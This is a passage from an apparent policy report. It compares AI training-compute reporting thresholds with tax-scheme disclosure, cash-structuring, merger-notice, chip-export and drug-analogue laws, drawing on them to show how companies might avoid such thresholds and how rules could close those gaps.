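Britain took a different approach in 2004 with its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules, which usually require the promoter to report a scheme soon after offering it to clients. A scheme is reportable if it is expected to give a tax advantage as one of its main benefits and has at least one "hallmark", a general feature typical of avoidance. Hallmarks include an unusually high fee, a wish to keep the scheme secret from competitors or the tax authority, and standard paperwork sold to many clients. The authority issues a reference number, which clients put on their tax returns.

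The promoter doesn't have to compare its scheme with a published one, so the regime can cover a new scheme before the authority knows it exists. The American categories for confidential fees and refundable fees can also do this, but the American list cannot. The reference number lets officials see how many people use a scheme without asking each client to explain it again.

The European Union adopted a similar system in a 2018 directive, DAC6, which covers cross-border arrangements. Advisers and other intermediaries must report these arrangements, normally within 30 days. If no intermediary has to report, the taxpayer must. According to KPMG's *CJEU decision on the validity of DAC6* (2024), some hallmarks count only if the arrangement also passes a "main benefit" test, which compares the arrangement's expected tax advantage with its other benefits. Other hallmarks apply whatever the motive.

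The general features vary a lot in precision. Hallmark A3 covers arrangements with substantially standardised documents or structures, a description that fits many ordinary financial products. Hallmark E3 covers transfers of business within a corporate group that are expected to cut the transferor's annual operating profit by more than half over the next three years. This threshold is numerical, but applying it requires a forecast of what the profit would have been without the transfer.

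### The challenge to DAC6

Belgian lawyers and tax advisers argued in court that the directive was too vague to be valid. They objected to the main benefit test, the deadline, and terms such as "arrangement", "participant" and "hallmark". The Belgian Constitutional Court referred the questions to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in its judgment of 29 July 2024, announced in *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024). According to KPMG, the court reasoned that legal certainty doesn't prevent legislators from using abstract terms, because they cannot foresee every case. A provision may leave some grey areas as long as it is clear in the vast majority of cases. The court also expected more from professionals than from the general public, because professionals can take advice and should take special care to assess the risks of their work.

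The judges gave "arrangement" its usual meaning of a mechanism, operation, structure or set-up, here one for tax planning. They also said that when an arrangement has several parts, the intermediary must report the whole, along with any part that is reportable by itself. An adviser therefore cannot avoid filing by dividing a reportable arrangement into parts that are not reportable by themselves.

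The ruling settled whether the directive is valid, but a valid directive can still be hard to apply. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the official evaluation of EU tax cooperation, appeared sixteen months later. Loyens & Loeff's *European Commission publishes second evaluation of the Directive on Administrative Cooperation*, a law firm's summary, reports that the evaluation found the main benefit test and hallmarks including A3 and E3 ambiguous. Countries applied them differently, which created legal uncertainty and raised compliance costs. The reports filed under the directive also varied in quality and completeness.

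Taxpayers and advisers asked for practical examples and wanted the Commission to reconsider whether some hallmarks were still relevant. Several governments asked for new hallmarks for specific practices, such as moving dividends around to reduce tax and certain arrangements involving crypto-assets. A hallmark that narrow is almost a listed scheme, so the Europeans were moving towards the mixture that the Americans already had.

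On 24 June 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed rewriting the directive. Grant Thornton's *DAC recast key changes to EU tax transparency framework* says the proposal would significantly narrow what has to be reported under DAC6, and PwC's *EC proposes a more proportionate approach to administrative cooperation and tax compliance* says it aims for a more uniform main benefit test. The proposal would also use a similarity test to protect companies, by stopping member states from requiring extra reports on "the same or substantially similar data".

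### Did anyone use the reports?

The best-known European figure covers the whole system of tax cooperation. The Commission credited that system with about €6.8 billion in extra revenue a year between 2018 and 2023, according to PwC's *Second evaluation of the EU DAC* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *EU Tax Data Exchange Regime Nets €6.8 Billion in Revenues* (2025) attributes €5.6 billion of it to country-by-country reporting, in which multinationals list their profits and taxes for each country. The remaining €1.2 billion or so covers everything else, including bank account data and tax rulings, so DAC6 can account for only part of it.

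Revenue is also an incomplete measure. A report might lead a government to close a loophole before many people use it, and the money this saves never appears as extra tax collected. An adviser may also abandon a scheme rather than report it. But a tax authority may receive thousands of forms and never read most of them. The share of reports that officials followed up would be more informative, provided they recorded which reports led to an audit or a change in the law.

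Counts of disclosures are harder still to interpret. Under the American rule each participant files for each year, so one shelter with 500 users can produce 500 forms a year, whereas a British promoter normally reports the scheme once. Counts can also change when the rules do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.6011–4* (2004) required taxpayers to report certain transactions that looked very different in a company's accounts and on its tax return, and certain transactions involving assets held only briefly. By 2013 both categories were gone, so the count could fall even if taxpayers behaved exactly as before.

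Suppose promoters sell 100 reportable schemes in one year and disclose 80 of them, while cautious advisers make 70 unnecessary filings, so the authority receives 150 reports. Five years later promoters still sell 100 schemes but disclose only 60, and better guidance has cut unnecessary filings to 20. The authority now receives 80 reports, 47 percent fewer, although avoidance hasn't changed and the number of undisclosed schemes has doubled from 20 to 40. A minister might wrongly cite the drop in reports as evidence that the rule had nearly halved avoidance.

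A fall in disclosures therefore doesn't show whether the rule deterred schemes or led people to hide them. Random audits would help, because they find undisclosed schemes at a rate that doesn't depend on who chose to file. An AI regulator could have the same problem after one year with few reports, and with only a dozen or so large runs to count, two missing reports would look like a trend.

### The worked example with a tax-style rule

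Suppose a regulator lists "training a general-purpose model with at least T operations" and copies the American test. A project would then be substantially similar to the listed activity if its developer expects similar capabilities and the project is either factually similar or based on a similar strategy. A hallmark rule could instead require a report on any plan with a certain feature, such as reinforcement learning on a very large model or training on a reportable model's answers.

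| Version | List with a similarity clause | Hallmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | Reportable: the two stages are steps in one plan | Reportable as a whole, even if neither stage is |
| B: another company does the stage | Reportable if the stages form one plan; each company that knows of it files | Reportable as a whole by whoever has the duty |
| C: distilled from an older model | Arguable: similar capabilities, but perhaps a different strategy | Reportable if copying a large model is a hallmark |

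The tax rule handles Version B better than SB 53 does, because each participant has its own duty to report if it knows, or has reason to know, where its benefit came from. The duty doesn't depend on finding a single person who conducted the whole project. Two companies might report the same model, but that is a much smaller problem than a missing report.

Version C shows the limits of the analogy. A taxpayer knows what tax result it wants before it signs anything, and the sales documents for Cronin's plan stated that result. A developer can't test a distilled model before training it, so a similarity clause would work better for a report filed at the end of training than for one filed beforehand. American drug law also uses the phrase "substantially similar", but applies it to chemical structures and effects.

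## Staying below a numerical limit: cash reports, merger notices and AI chips

Most AI reporting rules use a numerical limit and have no similarity clause, so rules on cash, mergers and chip exports are closer precedents than the tax rules. In each case people stayed outside the rule by changing an amount, a specification or the legal form of a deal, and the authorities responded differently.

### Adding up a day's cash

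An American bank must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The report identifies the person at the counter and the person the transaction is for. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury office that lets police and tax investigators search its database. This rule is easier to enforce than one that makes AI developers report on themselves, because the customer files nothing and the bank usually has no reason to hide a customer's deposit.

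Since 1987 banks have also had to add transactions together. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, several transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and the cash in, or the cash out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's American branches count as one bank. A shop that deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has therefore made a reportable deposit of $11,000, whatever its reason for making two deposits.

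A rule that adds up small transactions doesn't require anyone to prove a motive, but the bank has to know that the transactions belong together. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that banks differed on when to start recording who was at the counter. Some recorded everyone, one large bank started at $500, and three others recorded nobody below $10,000. The rule gives banks a reason to record every small transaction, since any one might later push a total over the limit.

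A bank should add up the cash of commonly owned businesses if they are run together, but a shared owner isn't enough by itself. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* gives the example of a person who owned three separately incorporated businesses and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. The affiliate clauses in the state AI laws are simpler to apply, because they depend on control and not on how the companies handle their money.

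### Structuring, and what Ratzlaf had to know

Adding up transactions doesn't work when a customer uses several banks, because each bank sees only the transactions it handles. In 1986 Congress therefore made it a crime to "structure" cash transactions, which means dividing them to avoid a report. The offence applies to the customer and covers transactions with any number of banks. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the person structured transactions while breaking another law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

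In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack. When he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash, the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. He then bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, from several banks. He admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports, but said he hadn't known that this was illegal.

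The court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, so prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote. She rejected the government's argument that nobody divides payments innocently, giving the example of a shopkeeper who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

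According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived manual, the decision forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases because investigators had collected no evidence of what defendants knew about the law. People already convicted also petitioned to have their convictions overturned.

Congress responded within nine months by removing the word "willfully" from the offence, effective 23 September 1994. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report. Ginsburg's shopkeeper could be convicted under the new wording even if her money came from a legal source and she had never heard of structuring.

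A law against dividing training runs would have to settle the same point. The point would matter less in practice, because a company planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars normally has lawyers who know the rules. Proving why the company divided the run would be harder, since honest developers also train in stages.

### What happens to 21 million reports

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a million more than the year before. They also filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, in which a bank describes transactions that look criminal, including apparent structuring. Officials searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times.

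GAO found that investigators used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the 167 million cash reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. This figure is rough, because an investigator can read some details in the search results without opening a report, or download thousands of reports and read none.

Cash reports seem to help more with existing cases than with finding new ones. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 66.8 percent of the criminal investigations the agency opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report on file. But only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with any kind of report to FinCEN, and 9.2 percent of those, or about 1 percent of all its investigations, began with a cash report.

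Much of this material comes from the rule on adding transactions together. In about 89 percent of the investigations with a cash report on the main subject, at least one report combined several transactions. Very large combined reports are less helpful. One bank told GAO of reports naming more than 750 parties, and some officials said such reports can group people who have no connection to each other.

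The $10,000 limit has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO estimates that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress called for a higher limit. FinCEN's director said that Treasury officials might act on this, though they had left a higher limit out of a related proposal.

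The existing exemptions don't reduce the number of reports much. Large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a low-risk customer costs more, and exposes the bank to more legal risk, than filing the report. An exemption for low-risk AI developers could have just as little effect if claiming it took more work than filing a short notice.

One good argument for keeping the limit low comes from many law-enforcement officials, who told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports and are then easier to catch in other ways. Banks flagged structuring more than 900,000 times a year between 2019 and 2023. But the argument depends on a bank watching the customer, and a developer that trains on its own chips has no equivalent observer unless an auditor or employee speaks up.

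### Looking past the form of a merger

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions and wait before completing them. Officials use the waiting period to check whether a deal would harm competition. These requirements depend on the size of the deal and exactly what the buyer acquires, so companies can sometimes avoid them by restructuring the deal.

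The one-sentence rule against this dates from 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the act and apply it to "the substance of the transaction". In one of its examples, a company sells a chain of twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the limit, then $50 million before inflation adjustments, but officials would treat them as one reportable sale of $60 million.

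Purpose alone doesn't make a deal reportable. A buyer can deliberately stop at $49 million of shares when the limit is $50 million, and the FTC accepts this because the deal really is below the limit. The rule applies only when

the parties meant to avoid or delay notice AND the real deal was reportable.

FTC staff decide the first part by asking whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. The rule doesn't apply if a company chose a structure for its tax advantages and, as a side effect, no longer had to file. But an otherwise legitimate business reason is no defence if the company could achieve its aim only by filing late, as in Canon's purchase of a Toshiba subsidiary.

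### Canon and the company that paid $900

In early 2016 Toshiba was recovering from an accounting scandal and needed money before its financial year ended on 31 March. It agreed to sell Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon, but there was no time to notify the competition authorities and wait for approval. *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes how the companies arranged the sale instead.

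| Step | What happened | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toshiba divided ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and a set of options | It separated the votes from nearly all the value |
| 2 | A new company, MS Holding, bought the voting shares for $900 | Toshiba no longer owned the subsidiary |
| 3 | Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options | Toshiba had its money before 31 March |
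| 4 | Canon notified the authorities, got approval and used its options in December | Canon took formal control |

Neither purchase in March formally required notice. But MS Holding was going to give up its shares later for a fixed sum, so it would not gain or lose from how the business performed. Canon had taken on that risk in March, so the American authorities treated March as the date of the real sale. The FTC was especially concerned that Toshiba had given up the business before officials could decide whether the deal harmed competition.

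Canon and Toshiba settled in June 2019 for $2.5 million each, according to the FTC's *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019). Troutman's *Modest Antitrust Settlement for HSR Avoidance Still Raises Concerns for Smaller Deals* notes that each had faced statutory penalties of more than $6 million. Canon paid about 0.04 percent of the purchase price, which a company in a hurry might well consider worthwhile. Because the companies settled, no American court had to decide how far the rule extends.

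The European Commission fined Canon €28 million for the same deal, and the General Court of the European Union dismissed Canon's appeal in *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022). Slaughter and May's *Canon loses gun-jumping appeal at General Court* explains that the Commission only had to show that an early step contributed, even partially, to the change of control, not that Canon had gained control before approval. An AI law could apply the same test by making any training stage reportable if it contributes to a model whose total training compute exceeds the threshold.

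Sullivan & Cromwell's *EU Merger Control* (2022) says an anonymous complainant, presumably a losing bidder, approached the Commission before it opened its investigation. Rivals know what is normal in their industry and may notice a strange arrangement before officials do.

### A deal that really is different

FTC warnings can also work before a deal closes. In November 2025 the FTC wrote to Novo Nordisk about its plan to buy the drug developer Metsera and pay $6 billion before seeking approval, and compared the plan with Canon's. Pfizer, which already had clearance for its own offer, bought Metsera instead.

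In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive and many of its main engineers. Groq could still license the same technology to others. The FTC has long held that buying a non-exclusive licence isn't an acquisition of assets, so it doesn't require a merger notice, and neither does hiring people. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this structure to avoid scrutiny.

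HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule doesn't cover such deals without further evidence of subterfuge. Groq still exists and can still sell licences, no intermediary holds anything for Nvidia, and the arrangement won't become a purchase later. Law firms that advise on mergers prefer a narrow rule, but the argument fits the FTC's position that avoidance doesn't matter unless the real deal was reportable. The result would be different if the licence were exclusive in practice, for example because Groq closed down after granting it.

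An avoidance rule is therefore useful against splitting and against intermediaries that exist only on paper. It is much less useful against substitution, and it makes the law less predictable. For example, FTC staff advised in 2003 that a special dividend could never count as an avoidance device, but later withdrew that advice.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

Export controls give companies a stronger reason to redesign a product than a reporting rule does, because a controlled chip needs a licence that the government may refuse. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which later proposed the AI reporting rule, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions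 of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so slowing the links was enough to avoid the controls. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the same kind of change to the faster H100 to make the H800.

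Nvidia announced the chips openly, and the rule allowed them, just as the merger rules allow a purchase of $49 million. The chips were still useful for training despite their slower links. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on link speed. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence however slowly it communicated. The bureau also expected companies to sell smaller chips that buyers could combine, so it added a measure of density:

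performance density = performance score / chip area in square millimetres.

The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and so a density of about 6.0. A chip with half the area and half the performance would score only 2,496 but have the same density. The new rule covered such a chip, because the rule also restricted data-centre chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Companies could sell many chips somewhat below these limits to China after giving the bureau 25 days' notice, during which the bureau could demand a licence application.

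| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 limits? | Under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision. Its score was just below 2,400, where the notice requirement began for chips of its density. It had about 15 percent of the H100's computing performance but could read its memory roughly a fifth faster. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model is answering questions, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters.

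### Controls on use, and letters to one company

American export law also has catch-all controls that don't depend on a chip's specifications. One, introduced in October 2022, requires a licence for many ordinary chips if the seller knows they are going into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately asking no questions.

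In May 2025 the bureau applied this approach to training. It warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or cloud computing if they knew a customer based in China would use them to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Relabelling the project or choosing a weaker chip doesn't avoid such a control. But the government has to prove what the seller knew, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that the seller may not know which ones matter to the customer.

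The bureau can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular product, without first changing the published limits. It sent Nvidia such a letter in August 2022, before the general rule came out, and another in April 2025 about the H20 chip. According to Nvidia's notice to investors, the second letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. This test of similarity was fairly precise, because Nvidia could look up the figures. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

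A letter takes effect quickly and leaves its recipient little doubt about what it covers. But it doesn't bind a competitor that hasn't received one, and other companies may not learn of it. The bureau also has to know about a product before it can send a letter. That was easy with the H20, which Nvidia sold openly, but would be much harder with an AI model that its developer used only internally.

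The government later relaxed its position for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of its limits. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the bureau added memory speed to its published test, but in a rule that made sales easier. It began to consider licences case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' performance before export.

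### What each repair requires

| Repair | What the authority must know or prove | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding transactions together | That the bank knew they were by or for the same person | Transactions at different banks or on different days |
| Offence of structuring | That the customer meant to avoid a report | Cases with no evidence of purpose |
| Avoidance rule for mergers | The purpose, and that the real deal was reportable | Deals that are different in substance |
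| Changed metric for chips | Which measurable features make the chip useful | The next design, if it is strong in a feature nobody measures |
| Control on end use | What the seller knew about the buyer's plans | Sellers that honestly don't know |
| Letter to one company | That the product exists and matters | Unknown products and other companies |

For training runs, the best first step is to add up the compute used in all stages, because the developer already has the figures. An AI law shouldn't copy the cash rule's one-day period, since training can last for months. The European guidelines and California's SB 53 already count compute over the life of a model.

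An avoidance rule could support a counting rule by covering arrangements between companies that its drafters didn't foresee, but it would probably be a poor main rule. If a developer hires a contractor for reinforcement learning because the contractor is better at it, the benefit doesn't come from avoiding a report, so the arrangement would stand under the FTC's test.

Changing the metric works against substitution, which the other repairs handle badly, but the change always comes late. The bureau took a year to restrict the A800 and about a year and a half to restrict the H20. For reporting rules on AI training runs, the 25-day notice may be the most useful part of the chip rules. A developer somewhat below the main threshold could send a one-page notice, and the regulator could ask for a full report if the project looked important.

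### When several cloud companies each see a part

Suppose a developer rents computing power from three cloud companies because none has enough chips available, and uses 0.4T at each. The developer knows the total is 1.2T, but no cloud company sees a run above T. A regulator that relies on cloud companies to check developers' figures would have the same problem as a bank whose customer also uses other banks.

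Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do, and report high-risk ones to the government. Another proposal would let cloud companies share information with each other, so that somebody can add up each customer's use across companies.

Banks already have such a system. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN counted more than 7,200 registered institutions in fiscal year 2025. About 1,690 institutions mentioned the system in about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent of the total. These figures understate its use because some exchanges never lead to a report. Even so, a voluntary system seems to leave a lot of information unshared.

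There are far fewer large cloud companies than banks, which would make an exchange simpler to run. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models and rent chips to other developers. A developer would have good reason to object if its competitors could discuss how much computing power it was using. It would be safer for each cloud company to report its large customers to a government office, which could add up the amounts without showing one company another's figures.

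That office would need a reliable way to recognise the same customer under different company names. It would also have no record of chips that a developer owned itself or rented abroad, unless the law covered those separately. A total of 1.2T wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a reportable model, because the customer might have trained three unrelated ones, so the office would still have to ask the customer.

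### The worked example with these repairs

The table applies three repairs to the earlier example. The first adds together all training on one model by or on behalf of one developer. The second adds an avoidance rule like the FTC's to a law that otherwise applies to each run separately. The third, modelled on the chip rules, requires a short notice for any run above 0.1T.

| Version | Adding stages together | Avoidance rule | Short notice above 0.1T |
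|---|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | Reportable: 1.1T | Reportable only if the developer divided the run to avoid a report | Notice at 0.8T |
| B: another company does the stage | Reportable if it works for the developer | Reportable only if the companies chose the arrangement to avoid a report | Notices from both companies |
| C: distilled from an older model | Not reportable: 0.2T | Probably not reportable: the new run really is 0.2T | Notice at 0.2T |

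The short notice is the only one of the three that reveals Version C, and it doesn't require a definition of distillation. It would also cover many harmless projects, since every developer with a training run between 0.1T and T would have to file one. With T at 10^26 operations, the notice would begin at 10^25, a level that fewer than 20 organisations had passed by the end of 2024. A regulator could read that many one-page notices, whereas FinCEN's investigators cannot read all 21.5 million cash reports.

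## Redesigned substances: drug analogues and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Makers of recreational drugs have for decades redesigned their products to get around drug laws, much as Nvidia twice redesigned its chips to fit American export limits. A chemist can turn a banned drug into a substance that no law mentions, often with much the same effect, by swapping one small group of atoms for another. *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene*, a toxicology paper, gives the United Nations' count of 1,446 new psychoactive substances in 153 countries since 2008. The European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 in Europe at the end of 2024.

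Legislators have tried banning substances that resemble a listed drug, whole chemical families, and any substance with a certain effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their intended purpose. Most of the drug laws carry prison sentences, so courts insist on clearer wording than they would for a reporting requirement.

### The American analogue law

American law sorts controlled drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and includes heroin and LSD. In the 1980s underground chemists were selling slightly altered versions of scheduled drugs, and Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The act tells courts to treat an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II as if it were in Schedule I. It applies to a substance with

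similar structure AND (similar or stronger effect OR a seller who claims or intends one) AND human consumption as its purpose.

The first AND is missing from the statute. The House of Representatives' draft included it, but the final text dropped it without explanation. In *US v Damon S Forbes* (1992), prosecutors argued that a similar effect was enough by itself. Judge Babcock of the federal court in Denver rejected that reading because it could make analogues of alcohol and caffeine, and even of powdered sugar if someone sold it as cocaine. Other courts have also required a similar structure.

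Some sellers used labels to try to avoid the condition about human consumption. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court described one such seller, Stephen McFadden, who supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine. He compared them to cocaine when selling them, but often labelled them "not for human consumption". Other labels named banned compounds and claimed that the product contained none of them or their analogues.

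Congress made this kind of relabelling less useful in 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, such a label cannot by itself prove that a product was not for consumption. Courts may also consider the price, the marketing, whether the product works for its advertised purpose, and whether the seller meant to avoid the drug laws. McFadden's customer resold his powders for $30 to $70 a gram, a high price for bath salts. An AI law could treat the word "experimental" the same way, and consider how many people use the model and what they pay for it.

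### Which part of the molecule matters

The defendants in Forbes allegedly sold alpha-ethyltryptamine (AET), which the drug company Upjohn had developed as an antidepressant in 1960. It left the market after some patients suffered toxic side effects, but it was not a scheduled drug, and the public could still order it from chemical suppliers. The government claimed AET was an analogue of two scheduled hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

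Nobody disputed what the molecules looked like, but the expert witnesses compared different parts of them.

| Witness | What he compared | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Sapienza, government chemist | All three belong to the tryptamine family | Similar |
| Roger Ely, government chemist | The nitrogen group has one carbon attachment in AET and three in DMT and DET | Not similar |
| James Ruth, university pharmacologist | Minor changes to DMT or DET cannot produce AET | Not similar |

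Sapienza himself accepted that reputable scientists disagreed even about the method for comparing structures.

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give people fair warning of what it forbids, or if it allows arbitrary enforcement. Babcock found both faults and dismissed the case. The defendants could not have worked out whether AET was covered, since the government's chemists couldn't agree. Prosecutors had also declined to charge Damon Forbes over AET in 1990, citing Ely's analysis. The same office charged him in 1992, though only the prosecutors and their choice of chemist had changed.

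The ruling covered only one substance in unusual circumstances, and Babcock accepted that "substantially similar" might be clear enough in other cases. The government put AET on the schedules the following year, which settled its legal status but left open whether its chemical structure was substantially similar to that of a controlled drug.

Later challenges have often failed. Beam (2002), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld Thomas Washam's conviction for distributing an analogue of the sedative GHB. Another case, heard by the Eleventh Circuit appeals court, involved GBL, which has no effect until the body converts it into GHB. The trial judge had refused to dismiss the charges because he saw no reason for anyone to swallow GBL except to get GHB. An AI equivalent would be to stop training a model just short of a reporting limit and release it to customers who could easily finish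 the training.

These challenges usually fail because people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague, a principle the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia set out in *United States v. Klecker* (2002). This protects the statute but does little for someone with a borderline substance. In *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs*, Brisson (2020) objects that jurors must choose between rival chemists, while drug makers watch the schedules and quickly alter any substance listed. In their 2024 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Felman, Yanes and Breslow were still asking the Supreme Court to examine the similarity test.

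### What the seller has to know

Babcock had also criticised the analogue law because, as he read it, a defendant did not have to know that the drug resembled a banned one. In McFadden's case, the trial judge told jurors they could convict McFadden if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects like those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors also had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance.

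Prosecutors can prove the seller's knowledge in two ways. They can show that he knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The court added that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness because it narrows the ban and limits prosecutors' discretion.

The second way is awkward in a case like Forbes. A seller could know AET's exact chemical structure and still not know whether it was "substantially similar" to DMT's, because the experts had no agreed way of deciding. Chief Justice John Roberts raised a related worry by asking readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. The answer is hydrocodone, but many people who know both names would have to guess.

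### Banning a chemical family

Fentanyl is a prescription painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Around 2016, illegal laboratories began producing many new variants of it. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could ban a variant by temporary order, but this typically took over a year, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). More variants appeared in the meantime.

In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, and Congress made this permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). Under the act, a substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five modifications, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another or attaching one of several named groups at a particular place. The government may publish a list of members, but a substance that fits the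 definition is banned even if it isn't on the list.

This is a closed definition that covers substances nobody has made yet. A chemist can check a drawing of a molecule against the five modifications without judging whether it is similar to another substance. AET would have caused much less trouble under such a rule.

But the definition can cover harmless substances and miss dangerous ones. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) puts the class at thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects, and some may be inactive. Dangerous opioids can also fall outside the definition, either because they are unrelated to fentanyl or because they involve a modification other than the five it lists. GAO mentions two close relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, that turned out to have no potential for abuse.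 A research organisation also told GAO that naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is similar in structure to a controlled drug.

Controlling a whole class of substances can make it harder to find out which ones are harmless. By 2020 the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who had applied to study fentanyl-related substances, taking a median of 56 days after receiving a complete application. But some research organisations told GAO that getting every approval, including those from states and universities, could take more than a year, and that students and junior scientists avoided the subject. The DEA's figures don't include people who never applied. The 2025 act lets some researchers who already hold a registration start 30 days after sending a notice.

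### Whether the class ban worked

GAO examined law enforcement encounters with fentanyl variants from 2016 to 2019. Encounters with variants that the DEA had not listed individually fell after the class ban, but GAO did not determine why. China's own class ban, introduced in May 2019, may explain part of the fall. Listing a variant individually also removes it from this category, so the count can fall even if the drugs are no less common.

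Sentencing figures are also inconclusive. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* reports that federal courts sentenced 126 people for trafficking fentanyl analogues in fiscal year 2019 and 348 in 2024. Over the same period, the number sentenced for trafficking fentanyl itself rose from 895 to 3,639, so the analogue share of the combined total fell from about 12 percent to 9 percent. Sentences come long after the crime and depend on what prosecutors choose to charge.

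There is better evidence that some makers changed to a different chemical family. In 2020 pharmacologists warned in *Activation of μ‐opioid receptors by MT‐45* that China's ban might increase the supply of opioids unrelated to fentanyl. One such family, the nitazenes, was already appearing. According to *Nitazenes*, a review, the Swiss company CIBA first made these drugs in the late 1950s but never got one approved, because they were too dangerous. Isotonitazene, identified in Europe and North America in 2019, was the first to spread widely.

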